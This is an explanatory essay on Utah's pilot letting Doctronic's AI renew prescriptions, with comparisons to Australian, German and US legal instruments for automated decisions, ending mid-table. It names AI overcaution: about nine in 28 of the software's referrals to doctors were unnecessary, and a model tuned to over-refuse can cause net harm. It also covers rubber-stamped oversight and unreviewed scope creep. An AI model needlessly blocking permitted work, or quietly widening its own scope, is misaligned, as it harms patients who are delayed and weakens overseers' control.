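# Routine Renewals as the First Legal Authority Given to AI Systems

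## What it means to give an AI system legal authority

Legal authority is permission, under law or contract, to make a decision that changes someone's rights, money, treatment or property. A doctor has it over prescriptions, and a shop manager has it over refunds up to some amount. Computers have informed such decisions for decades, and where the rule was simple enough they have applied it without a person. AI systems can now handle cases that need a conversation and some judgement, and some governments and companies have begun to let them decide those cases. Some of the first were routine, recurring decisions. In October 2025, for example, Utah signed a contract under which an AI system may renew prescriptions.

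### One renewal, three arrangements

Suppose a man takes lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, and has run out of refills. His doctor chose the drug and the dose a year ago, so the remaining decision is whether he should keep taking it. This is a renewal task, a repeated decision about whether to continue something that an earlier decision granted.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is, despite its title, the signed contract with the health company Doctronic. It sets out how software can handle such a request. The man proves his identity and photographs his pill bottle. The software matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and checks a national prescription network for anything more recent. It asks why he takes the drug, whether it is working, what else he takes,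 and whether he has new symptoms, allergies or illnesses. It then compares his answers with clinical guidelines. The legal position can change completely without any change to these steps.

In the simplest arrangement, the software drafts a renewal, and a doctor reads the patient's answers and decides whether to sign it. The draft itself has no legal force, so the software has no more authority than a paper questionnaire.

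Alternatively, the software decides and a doctor checks each decision before it goes to the pharmacy and takes effect. This is called prior review. The patient may notice no difference, but the doctor now looks for a reason to object to the software's decision instead of forming a view from scratch. The clinic can also now measure concordance, the share of cases in which the software and the human reviewer reach the same decision.

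It is debatable whether software under prior review has any authority yet, because its decisions take effect only after a doctor approves them. On the page for its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah office described this stage of its pilot as one in which a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said of the same stage, in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that doctors were in the loop but "the AI is still doing all the work". Both descriptions can be accurate, and which one matters more depends on how carefully the doctors read, since a doctor who clears each renewal in three seconds reviews very little. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks AI systems by the role left to the user, and lists rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem for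 the role of approver because people who have disengaged approve with less care.

Under the last arrangement, the software decides, the prescription goes straight to the pharmacy, and a doctor looks at a sample of cases later. This is a form of retrospective review, in which a human checks some or all decisions after they take effect. The software clearly exercises authority here, because the man may have been taking the tablets for weeks by the time a doctor opens his file. The doctor can telephone him and have the software corrected, but cannot undo the doses. The Utah contract moves from prior review to retrospective review of every case, and then to retrospective review of a monthly sample.

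Now suppose the man mentions a dry cough, a known side effect of lisinopril. The software should escalate the case, which means passing it to a human because it falls outside set limits. In the Utah contract, the triggers for escalation include clinical complexity, conflicting information and signs of a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. If the identity match fails, the software instead turns the request away and offers a technical support address. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells companies to treat escalation as the tool working correctly, so that they gain nothing by escalating less. Still, most escalation depends on the software detecting that it should stop, so a doctor won't learn of the man's cough if he doesn't think to mention it and the questions don't draw it out.

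In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Board (2026) objected to the idea of a routine renewal. It argued that every refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making, and that patients who refill without them may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. State officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the software must carry out a full assessment in every phase. Both sides therefore agree that a renewal is a new decision, even though it resembles the last one, but they disagree about whether a licensed person has to make it.

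### Ability, permission and responsibility

An AI system's legal permission to act is separate from its technical ability, or how often it gets the answer right. Feng and colleagues make a similar distinction in design terms, since developers can choose how far a system acts without its user independently of how capable it is. A strong system may have to ask before every step, while a weaker one may run alone on a simple, well-defined task. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains, so even a system that judged every renewal perfectly would have had no right to issue one. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that what the pilot does "would not be legally possible without the sandbox",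 the state's program for relaxing named rules under supervision.

Strictly speaking, the contract gives the permission to Doctronic rather than to its software. The company "may, using its artificial intelligence technology, authorize the renewal". An AI system's "legal authority" is therefore shorthand for authority that a company or public body holds and exercises through software, whether the permission comes from a statute, a waiver or a private contract. The shorthand is useful because it identifies cases in which no person makes the individual decision. Some observers think this description understates what has happened. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. Utah's position is that it has adjusted how one rule applies to one product.

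Whoever is legally responsible for a decision must answer for it if it turns out badly. Delegating a decision means handing it to another person or system while keeping some responsibility for it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegation from merely dividing up work because delegation also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

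In the lisinopril case, the software can carry out the renewal, the company holds the permission to do so, and a physician is named on the prescription. According to the Utah office, each prescription is issued under the licence of an overseeing physician, and the company must carry malpractice cover for AI-related risk or insure itself. In the contract, however, the state's licensing division promises not to take certain enforcement action against a provider whose only part in the renewal was to be the named prescriber. The patient can still sue, so the physician remains answerable in court despite being partly protected from action by the licensing division.

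The permission in this case covers a named list of drugs, but responsibility is defined far less exactly, and it is unknown how a court would divide the blame. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not worked this out, mostly because nobody had yet asked them to. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an opinion piece in *JAMA Health Forum*, noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. The Utah office now states that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

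### Five ways for an authority to grow

The scope of an authority is the set of limits on which tasks, people and amounts it covers, how much human review it requires and how long it lasts. Engineers who build permissions for AI agents (systems that carry out actions as well as answer questions) write such limits directly into software. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a paper on identity and accountability for agents, gives the example of a user who lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission expires automatically. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) gives a longer list, including delegation that applies only under stated conditions, such as within a region, and delegation that is valid only if several people approve it.

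Each limit can move, and so an authority can grow in five ways.

| Way of growing | What changes | In the lisinopril example |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of task | What the software may decide | It may also adjust the dose or start a new drug |
| More people or volume | Whose cases it decides, and how many | It goes from one clinic's patients to a whole state's |
| Higher limits on money or risk | How much one decision may cost or harm | It may also renew blood thinners, where a mistake can cause bleeding |
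| Less human review | How many decisions a person checks, and when | Doctors stop checking every case first and sample afterwards |
| Longer duration | How long the permission lasts | A twelve-month trial becomes permanent |

A contract can expand an AI system's authority in one respect without changing it in others. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent with few tools may run without any supervision, while one with many tools may constantly ask for feedback. A regulator that counts only the approved tasks could therefore miss a large expansion of authority that came entirely from changes to the review schedule.

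In practice the limits affect one another, and a change in volume is the most likely to change another limit. Suppose, hypothetically, that a clinic's doctors have time to read 500 renewals a month and the software gets one renewal in 200 wrong. At 500 renewals a month, the doctors read everything and find two or three errors. If volume rises to 10,000 a month and the clinic hires nobody, they can read only 5%, even though nobody decided to reduce human review. The software now makes about 50 errors a month, but the doctors, reading a random 500 renewals, still find two or three, so they notice no change while more than 45 errors a month go unread. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from management studies, span of control, for the underlying problem of how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee.

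Risk per decision depends heavily on whether anyone can reverse the result. Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible tasks, such as executing a financial trade, need stricter controls than reversible ones, such as drafting an email. Retrospective review works best for reversible tasks, because a late correction still repairs most of the damage.

Duration matters because an end date forces somebody to review the authority. The Utah office says the Doctronic pilot, which permits the system to renew prescriptions, will not continue automatically past its first year, and the office must decide whether to extend it.

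### Planned extension and scope creep

A planned extension widens the scope of an AI system's authority according to criteria set before anyone used that authority. Scope creep can look identical to an outside observer, but nobody openly decided on the wider scope, or the evidence doesn't suit it.

Suppose a clinic's software renews blood-pressure drugs while doctors check a sample of the results, and in the seventh month it starts renewing antidepressants too. In one version, the contract signed before launch named antidepressants as the next step, to be added once doctors had checked 300 antidepressant renewals in advance and agreed with the software on at least 97% of them. The clinic ran the check, published the figure and approved the change. In another version, the vendor added antidepressants in a software update. Staff noticed in the ninth month, and the vendor pointed to the software's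 excellent record on blood-pressure drugs. Patients received the same service from the same day in both versions, but the record the vendor cited in the second gives little reason to think that the software will detect when a depressed patient is getting worse.

Some cases fit both definitions, and some fit neither. If the original contract had promised authority to renew antidepressants after 300 good blood-pressure renewals, the widening would have been both planned and creep, because the criterion tested the wrong task. If a clinic had no plan but gathered proper evidence on antidepressants and then openly decided to include them, neither term would apply. Setting criteria in advance is worthwhile, but it does not make up for relying on evidence about a different task.

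Scope creep resembles function creep, an older idea from the study of data systems. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. On this account, calling a change function creep is an accusation that alerts people that a series of apparently small steps has added up to a change of kind, and calls for a debate about it. Scope creep is the broader term because it includes a drop in human review even when the software does exactly what it did before. An essay from the AI Now Institute goes further and treats function creep as the normal way algorithmic systems work, while most writers treat it as an exception. If that is right, we should expect a grant of authority with no stated limits to spread, and anyone who claims that it won't has to justify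 that claim.

### Four settings

Prescription renewal is where a state has most explicitly relaxed its law to let software decide. Public benefits agencies must periodically recheck whether recipients still qualify, and software can complete some of those rechecks. AI customer service agents can issue refunds up to a limit the seller sets. Coding agents can merge changes into the shared version of a program that other people rely on. Only prescriptions and benefits involve renewal in the strict sense, but refunds and merges belong with them because they are also frequent, similar from case to case and easy to limit.

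All four raise the question of whether small grants of authority lead to larger ones. In the Marketplace report, Mello warns that people in medicine agree to one use of AI and soon find they have let in far more of it than they intended. Limits can also tighten, and Utah has already removed two drugs from Doctronic's list. When an authority grows, it matters which limits were loosened, who decided to loosen them, and whether the evidence came from the old task or the new one.

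## Why renewals are delegated first

Doctronic itself chose to start with renewals. In its proposal, which forms Schedule B of its contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the company called refills "an ideal starting point" because they place a heavy burden on the healthcare system and suit what its software can already do. It argued separately that a routine refill is a lower-risk encounter with a patient and could therefore "be subject to lower regulatory scrutiny". This safety claim needs its own evidence, because a task can waste a great deal of doctors' time and still be dangerous to automate.

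### What makes renewals easy to hand over

A renewal builds on a decision that a qualified person has already made, so the software never has to diagnose the patient. Under the proposal, it may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Similarly, a benefits recheck follows an earlier finding that the recipient was eligible, and a refund follows a recorded sale. However, earlier decisions go out of date. The original doctor might notice this, but may not know about the renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026).

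The software also has few answers to choose from. It can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, pass the request to a doctor, or reject it if it cannot verify the patient or the prescription. A doctor seeing a new patient chooses among hundreds of diagnoses, tests and treatments. A short list of answers makes the software easier to test and lets the company block anything outside the list. Choosing the right answer can still be hard, just as a jury may need weeks of evidence to choose between two verdicts.

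Renewals are common and tedious. Utah put them at roughly 80% of medication activity, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). Michelle Mello points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that patients who email a request are asking prescribers to do unpaid work on top of a crushing administrative load. Pharmacists lose time too, because patients often request refills without realising the prescription has expired, and the pharmacist must then contact the doctor's office. Doctronic argued that these problems persisted even after Utah let nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others prescribe.

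However, doctors may be able to reduce this clerical burden without AI. Doctronic cited an American Medical Association article on how doctors can save two hours a day with annual prescription refills. If a prescription is stable enough for software to renew every 90 days, a doctor could often authorise a year of refills at the outset. Software is more useful to patients who have lost touch with their doctor or can't get an appointment.

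Doctors already decide large numbers of renewals, so a company can compare its software's decisions with theirs. The comparison is imprecise because doctors also disagree among themselves. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the state's medical licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with Doctronic's software as often as they agreed with each other, which is reassuring only if the doctors' own standard is good.

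The evidence Doctronic offered before the pilot came from a study, co-written by both of its founders, of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The software's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints that patients have noticed, while a renewal decision often depends on a slow change in someone who feels fine, so good results in urgent care are weak evidence about renewals.

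Many wrong renewals are also reversible. A 30-day supply runs out on its own, and a month of unnecessary vitamin D does little damage. But a month of an unsuitable blood thinner can cause a bleed in the brain, which stopping the tablets does not undo.

### Low risk per decision, high risk in total

People who call a task low-stakes usually have a single decision in mind. A regulator who approves software for the task is approving all the decisions it will make, and can estimate their combined risk with a simple formula:

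**Expected harm = number of decisions × error rate × severity of each error**

If 100,000 renewals are made with one serious error per 10,000, the expected result is 10 serious harms. If 100 harder decisions, such as first prescriptions for patients with several illnesses, are made with one serious error per 100, the expected result is one. The renewals would be expected to harm ten times as many people, even though each harder decision is a hundred times riskier. The total damage would be equal only if an error in a harder decision did ten times as much damage as an error in a renewal.

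Doctors would also have made mistakes on the same 100,000 renewals, so the effect of delegation is the difference between the harm they would have caused and the software's 10 harms. Doctors would have harmed 20 people, 10 more than the software, if they made one serious error per 5,000 renewals, but only 5 people, 5 fewer than the software, if they made one per 20,000. Whether delegation reduces harm therefore depends on how well doctors do the job now, and there is little data on that. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) acknowledged that precise national figures on how closely clinicians review each renewal are limited.

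The harm an error can cause also varies enormously among routine renewals. The drug list in Doctronic's contract includes vitamin C, melatonin and fluoride, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the anti-platelet drug clopidogrel, and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. Aaron and Robertson (2026), in *The First AI Drug Prescriber*, drew attention to the corticosteroids, antidepressants, hormones and anticlotting agents on the list. Mello told Marketplace that most of the drugs are low risk, but the total harm could still be high. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 renewals are for blood thinners, and 8 of the 10 serious errors fall among them. The serious error rate is then one in 625 for blood thinners and one in 47,500 for everything else. Excluding blood thinners would remove 5% of the renewals and prevent 80% of the serious errors.

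So "renewal" is too broad to settle how much supervision a decision needs. Writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen call autonomous renewal inappropriate for drugs that need frequent dose changes and for patients whose condition could change rapidly, according to an extract on a physician's blog (gutsandgrowth, *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*). Utah's office also proposed tighter limits in its May memorandum, including dropping flecainide and adding screening questions about bleeding for three of the other drugs.

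A low-risk task can also set a major legal precedent. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) accepts that refilling stable medicines is less risky than diagnosis or surgery and is "ripe for automation". He still urges caution, because Utah has given software a power that people earn through years of education, supervised training, examinations and licensing. He thinks the state should settle how an AI system qualifies to prescribe before letting one handle even the easiest prescriptions.

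### The Board's letter and the state's reply

Doctronic had written that starting with refills would let the state medical board learn from the experience and craft suitable policies. The Utah Medical Licensing Board complained in a letter on 20 April 2026 that it learned of the agreement only once the system was live. The Board dated the agreement to 6 January, when the state announced it, although the parties had signed it in October. Alan Smith, the Board's chair, speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that members had essentially been told they had no say.

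The Board's clinical objection was that a refill only looks innocuous. Each time, it said, a practitioner has to adjust the dose if necessary, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and make sure the medicine still works. It asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The American College of Physicians (2026) made a similar case in June, adding that a doctor may discover while handling a refill request that a condition is getting worse. The editorial *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* treats medication use as one continuous process of choosing, monitoring and adjusting. If that is right, Doctronic can rely on the doctor's original decision less than it supposed, because that decision includes a commitment to keep checking.

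Mark Steinagel, the state's licensing director, and Zach Boyd, the head of its AI office, replied for the Utah Department of Commerce the next day and refused to suspend the pilot. Several medical professionals had reviewed it before launch, they wrote, and the state had adopted many of their suggestions. A physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The software could not handle controlled substances, start a drug or change a treatment plan, and patients would still have to see a physician at regular intervals. They also reminded the Board that its role was advisory and said it should have approved its letter in a public meeting.

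The Board was worried about software that renews prescriptions without a doctor. The state's strongest point was that a doctor was currently checking everything, but this answers the worry only for the first phase, because the state confirmed in the same reply that the checking would shrink in later phases. The limits on scope also apply in those phases, and they make the worst errors less severe by excluding opioids and other controlled drugs, but they are not evidence that software can carry out the reassessment the Board described. For that, the state relied on a promise that the system would have to be shown to be safe before each step.

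### What the prescriber can see

The May memorandum dealt with a more specific criticism, that Doctronic's software decides on renewals without the patient's full medical record. Surescripts, the prescription network it checks, shows only what pharmacies have dispensed, which the office called a "fill record". A full record, which the office called a "clinical narrative", could also show an abnormal kidney test, falling blood pressure, a new diagnosis or a hospital's decision to stop the drug.

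It then argued that people often renew prescriptions without the narrative too. Its comparison runs roughly as follows.

| Who decides | What they usually have | What they often lack |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist giving an emergency refill | The pharmacy's dispensing history and a conversation at the counter | Test results and doctors' notes |
| Telehealth clinician | The patient's account | Records from earlier providers |
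| Clinician clearing a clinic's refill queue | The clinic's records | A careful look at recent tests and changes |
| Emergency doctor | A physical examination and current vital signs | A long-term record |
| Doctronic's software | A photograph of the label, the dispensing history and the patient's answers | An examination, test results and doctors' notes |

On this basis, the office said, requiring full records would hold the software to a standard that several ordinary channels do not meet. It conceded that the comparison's main weakness is that pharmacists and emergency doctors can compensate for missing records with other information, such as a face-to-face conversation or an examination, which a text exchange with software does not reproduce. Missing records also matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

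Another problem with the pharmacist comparison is that an emergency refill in Utah covers 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, so it mainly supplies patients until they reach a prescriber. Mello distinguishes dispensing such a refill from renewing a prescription, which only licensed prescribers may do and pharmacists generally cannot.

The office answered its own concession by arguing that the drug list already left out the medicines for which a full record would matter most. This is hard to accept given the examples it used to show why records are useful: kidney tests for metformin, liver tests for statins, and a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking a common type of antidepressant. The contract's list includes metformin, several statins and antidepressants of that type. It also includes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that the kidneys clear.

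The comparison with refill queues raises a more basic disagreement, because the Board described what a refill requires and the office described what often happens. Doctronic had also written that clinicians often renew prescriptions without interacting with the patient. The Board's and the office's descriptions can both be accurate, so software that asks every patient about side effects could improve on common practice and still fall short of the Board's standard. Whether that improvement justifies using the software depends partly on other ways to improve the practice, such as giving clinicians more time for each refill.

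The office recommended a compromise. Doctronic must encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, but may still serve those who decline. A strict requirement would have shut out many people without a regular doctor. The office cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. These patients have the most to gain from an easier renewal, but their recent medical history is also the hardest to find.

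### Mello's assessment

Mello wrote her article in March, before the Board's letter, and took neither side in the later dispute. She thought the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand" because clinician shortages and the cost of visits are real obstacles, and many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that she also credited the contract with meaningful safeguards, including early physician review, escalation of complex cases and restrictions on the use of patient data.

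Mello's criticisms mostly concerned what would happen once doctors stepped back. There was little evidence of how the system performed, and nobody had planned an independent evaluation, though the state has since started one. She also warned, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, that vendors may be able to change a system significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

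Her point about preventive care exposes a gap in the expected-harm formula. Doctors use the expiry of a prescription to bring patients in and check for other health problems. Suppose the software correctly renews a woman's thyroid tablets for a year, and she skips the visit at which her doctor would have found diabetes. The formula leaves out this harm because the software made no error. Gerke and her colleagues raised a related concern, that AI refills without a defined end point could remove the conversations in which doctors persuade patients to stop drugs they no longer need. Requiring patients to see a clinician after a set number of renewals, as the Utah pilot does, reduces this harm but makes renewals somewhat less convenient.

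### Wrongful renewal and wrongful refusal

Refusing or delaying a renewal can also hurt people. The American College of Physicians warned that both inappropriate continuation and interruption of treatment can cause serious harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted that new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment, and cited an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. That figure covers every reason people stop, including cost and forgetfulness, so faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Gerke and her colleagues report that automated refill programs have increased adherence to drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. About three months into the pilot, however, the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

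The first five months of results give a rough idea of how often each kind of error might occur. Out of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewing 72 and passed 28 to a doctor. Based on percentages reported by TechTarget, reviewing doctors wanted more information in six or seven of the 72 and thought about nine of the 28 had been passed on unnecessarily. Unnecessary referrals were therefore slightly more common than recommendations the doctor was not ready to sign. However, wanting another laboratory result does not mean that the renewal was wrong, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on an economics blog, gives a higher agreement rate of 97% for the recommended renewals, but it counts a case as agreement if at least one of two doctors agreed.

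When the software declined to recommend a renewal, the patient got a telehealth appointment, so excess caution usually led to a delay. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. That is sensible while doctors are easy to reach and nobody knows the software's error rate well, but too much caution can cause more harm than it prevents. Suppose that software handling 100,000 requests causes 10 serious harms through wrongful renewals and delays 5,000 patients, of whom one in 1,000 comes to serious harm, for a total of 15. A more cautious version cuts the harms from wrongful renewals to 5 but delays 15,000 patients, which raises the total to 20. A regulator that counted only wrongful renewals would prefer the more cautious version.

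The risks of wrongly renewing a prescription and of delaying a renewal vary by drug. For a vitamin, neither error matters much. For apixaban, which many people take to prevent strokes caused by an irregular heartbeat, a wrongful renewal can lead to a bleed and a missed week can lead to a stroke. Passing the case to a doctor is therefore safe only if the doctor responds before the tablets run out, or if the patient gets a temporary supply until the doctor responds. Utah's emergency-refill rule already lets pharmacists provide one, and the May memorandum proposed a similar approach for apixaban and two related drugs, with a first fill of 30 days and a mandatory physician visit at about day 90.

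## The legal instruments that let software decide

Doctronic needed special permission because Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed people. In other fields, governments and companies have let software decide cases for decades under ordinary law. A statute can treat a computer's decision as an official's, or allow automation only where an official would have had no choice. A regulator can waive a rule for one company, a legislature can recognise the software itself as a decision-maker, and contract law can bind a business to the deals its software makes. These five instruments differ in who is responsible for a mistake, and some are far easier to extend than others.

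### Treating the decision as an official's

Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act, which dates from 2001, lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions that the minister could make under listed parts of migration law. The law treats the program's decision as the minister's own. If a program refuses a student's visa, the minister has legally refused it, even if no official has seen the application. The student can challenge the refusal just as if an official had made it.

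Under this legal fiction, the law attributes a program's output to an official, so nobody has to prove that a person thought about the case. The need for human thought became a problem in an Australian tax case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A tax officer entered details into a template, and the system generated a letter that seemed to accept a lump sum in full settlement of a man's tax debt. After he paid, the tax office demanded further interest. The Full Federal Court held, by two to one, that the letter did not record a decision to waive the interest, because a decision requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process.

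Attribution makes clear who is responsible but does little to limit what the software may do. Section 495A covers "computer programs" without distinguishing a fixed set of rules from a language model. It requires the minister to keep the program under control, but it is unclear how well the minister would have to understand a language model's behaviour to do that. The section requires no human review. A companion section lets the minister replace a decision if the program malfunctioned, but only with one more favourable to the applicant.

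### Automating only where there is no discretion

German law limits the kinds of decision that can be fully automated. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a binding decision in an individual case entirely by machine only if a legal provision allows automation for that kind of decision. The authority must also have no discretion over what to do and no latitude in judging whether the legal test is met. It remains the decision-maker, and people can challenge the result as they would any other official decision.

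Suppose a city must renew a parking permit for any resident who still lives in the zone and has paid the fee. Software could renew the permit if a legal provision allowed this. If the city "may" renew the permit after weighing the demand for spaces, an official has to decide. Whether software can decide therefore depends on how much judgement the decision needs, not on the stakes. Software could set a very large fee using a formula, but could not award a small discretionary grant.

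By this standard, prescription renewals would be a poor place to start. Deciding whether a drug still suits a patient takes the kind of judgement that the German rule reserves for people, even if the answer is nearly always yes. Utah treats doctors' agreement with the software as evidence that it judges well, but under the German rule a discretionary decision could not be automated however often doctors agreed with the software.

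One weakness of the German rule is that a decision without discretion can still depend on facts that a form leaves out. Section 24 of the same Act therefore requires an authority that uses automation to consider relevant facts that the person has raised but the automated process would miss. In practice, the authority needs a way to pass such cases to an official.

### Waiving a rule for one company

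Utah's legal instrument is a regulatory mitigation agreement, a sandbox contract that states which rules the state will relax, what the company may do and which safeguards it must follow. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) define it as permitting a company to use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede" that use. Both the state's AI office and the head of the agency that regulates the field must sign it. The company must show that the potential benefits to consumers are substantial and may outweigh the risks, and that the test is suitably limited in scale and duration.

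The definition took effect only on 6 May 2026, about six months after Doctronic signed its contract. The earlier law described regulatory mitigation as terms about restitution, time to fix a problem before penalties, reduced fines and "other terms" suited to the technology. It also implied that an agreement could waive legal requirements, which gave the state a basis for the Doctronic contract, but its definition did not plainly cover permission to do something otherwise illegal. The office had already used that power when the 2026 amendments made it explicit.

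The amendments also created the joint interpretation agreement, in which the office, an agency and a company settle how an existing rule applies to the company's product. This may appeal to companies that do not want to concede that they need a waiver.

Utah permits Doctronic to renew prescriptions, and Schedule A of the company's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy includes a promise that the state's licensing division will not take enforcement action against it for doing so without a licence. The promise lasts only while Doctronic keeps to the terms. It does not bind patients, other state bodies or the federal government, which keep whatever legal remedies they had. Doctronic must also cover any losses that the AI office and the licensing division suffer because of its work.

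The contract also changes some duties of care. Utah's telehealth law generally bars providers from prescribing to patients with whom they have no existing relationship based solely on an online questionnaire or a medical history written by the patient. The contract treats Doctronic's software as complying with that ban if it follows the steps in the company's own proposal. It also accepts the proposal's escalation procedure in place of the duty to know about local medical services and refer patients to them, and it exempts the software from the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. A waiver can therefore affect much more than who holds a licence, and these changes are not in the sentence that permits renewals.

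### The prescriber of record

The physician named on each Utah renewal, the prescriber of record, may never have seen the case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that a licensed physician approves every refill "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the software. Hospitals already use standing orders in a similar way, letting a nurse give a flu vaccine to anyone who meets a doctor's written criteria. In both cases the doctor approves a rule in advance instead of each use of it. But a standing order usually leaves a trained person to notice when the rule doesn't suit a patient, while in the later stages of the pilot the software has to detect this.

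The state's documents give two accounts of who decides. According to Schedule A, Doctronic authorises the renewal using its AI, but according to the FAQ, a licensed practitioner still issues the order. Schedule A's account explains why Doctronic needed a waiver, while the FAQ's account helps the prescription satisfy laws that Utah cannot waive.

One such law treats a prescription drug dispensed without a licensed practitioner's prescription as misbranded and makes selling it a crime. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, says Utah's waiver avoids this result but adds that it remains unclear whether a "practitioner" can be nonhuman. Federal law has a similar misbranding rule, and the law professor Sara Gerke points out in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) that state sandboxes can modify state requirements but not federal ones. If a court decided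 that only people can be practitioners, the legality of each sale might depend on whether the named physician had actually prescribed the drug.

The FAQ also assures patients that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", but the licensing division has promised not to enforce several of them against a physician who merely lends a name to the renewals. That promise applies only if the physician does not deal directly with a patient or another health care provider. A named prescriber who phoned a patient to check on a worrying answer could therefore lose some protection. The physician could still use the ordinary defence of having acted competently, but the condition gives named prescribers a reason to avoid contact with patients and other providers.

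### Recognising AI as a prescriber

A legislature could avoid the need for a named physician by making the software itself a prescriber. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), which U.S. Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI and machine-learning systems qualify as practitioners who may prescribe drugs under federal law.

LegisLetter's *H.R. 238* sets out two conditions that an AI system would have to meet. A state statute must authorise it to prescribe the particular drug, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices, must have approved, cleared or authorised the system. A state could, for example, accept the software for statins but not for blood thinners. It is debatable whether Utah's contract would meet the first condition. The state made it under a statute, but one that covers AI agreements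 in general and does not mention any drug.

A human prescriber can lose a licence, pay damages or go to prison, but these penalties mean little for software. Patients would probably sue the company that made or operated it, though the bill does not specify which company would be liable or what standard of care would apply.

The latest recorded step for H.R. 238 was its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, as a 2023 version did at the end of the previous Congress.

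States have been more active, and they disagree. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, the Associated Press reports, and many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI. Oregon, by contrast, has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title since January 2026, according to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* by the law firm Quarles & Brady. The law protects the title, so software could perhaps do some of a nurse's tasks under another name.

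### Deals made by electronic agents

Private businesses rarely need a waiver to let software make deals for them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to messages without a person's review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of the agents' actions or read the terms. An electronic agent can also contract with a person.

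The Act treats an electronic agent as a tool rather than an agent in the usual legal sense, so the business that uses it is the party to the contract and bears the consequences. A human agent, such as an estate agent, is a separate person who owes duties to a client and can be liable for breaking them. The drafters foresaw that AI might one day act autonomously and left the courts room to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

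Section 10 of the Act gives people some protection when they make a mistake in dealing with software. Suppose a woman orders 100 chairs from a retailer's software when she meant to order 10, and the software gives her no chance to correct the mistake. She can cancel the deal if she tells the retailer promptly, follows reasonable instructions about returning the chairs and has not benefited from them. A company whose own software offers too large a refund is not covered and has to rely on general contract law.

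Section 14 removes only one obstacle, the argument that a contract needs a human mind on each side. It does not give software any power that the business lacks. Doctronic could rely on Section 14 to have software agree with a patient on the terms of a service, but not to have it prescribe. A shop that is free to give refunds can let software give them without anyone's permission.

### What it takes to widen each permission

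The same instrument may treat a new kind of case and a cut in human review very differently.

| Instrument | To let software decide a new kind of case | To reduce human review |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution to an official (Australia) | The minister adds a provision by legislative instrument, or parliament passes an Act | The minister changes the arrangement |
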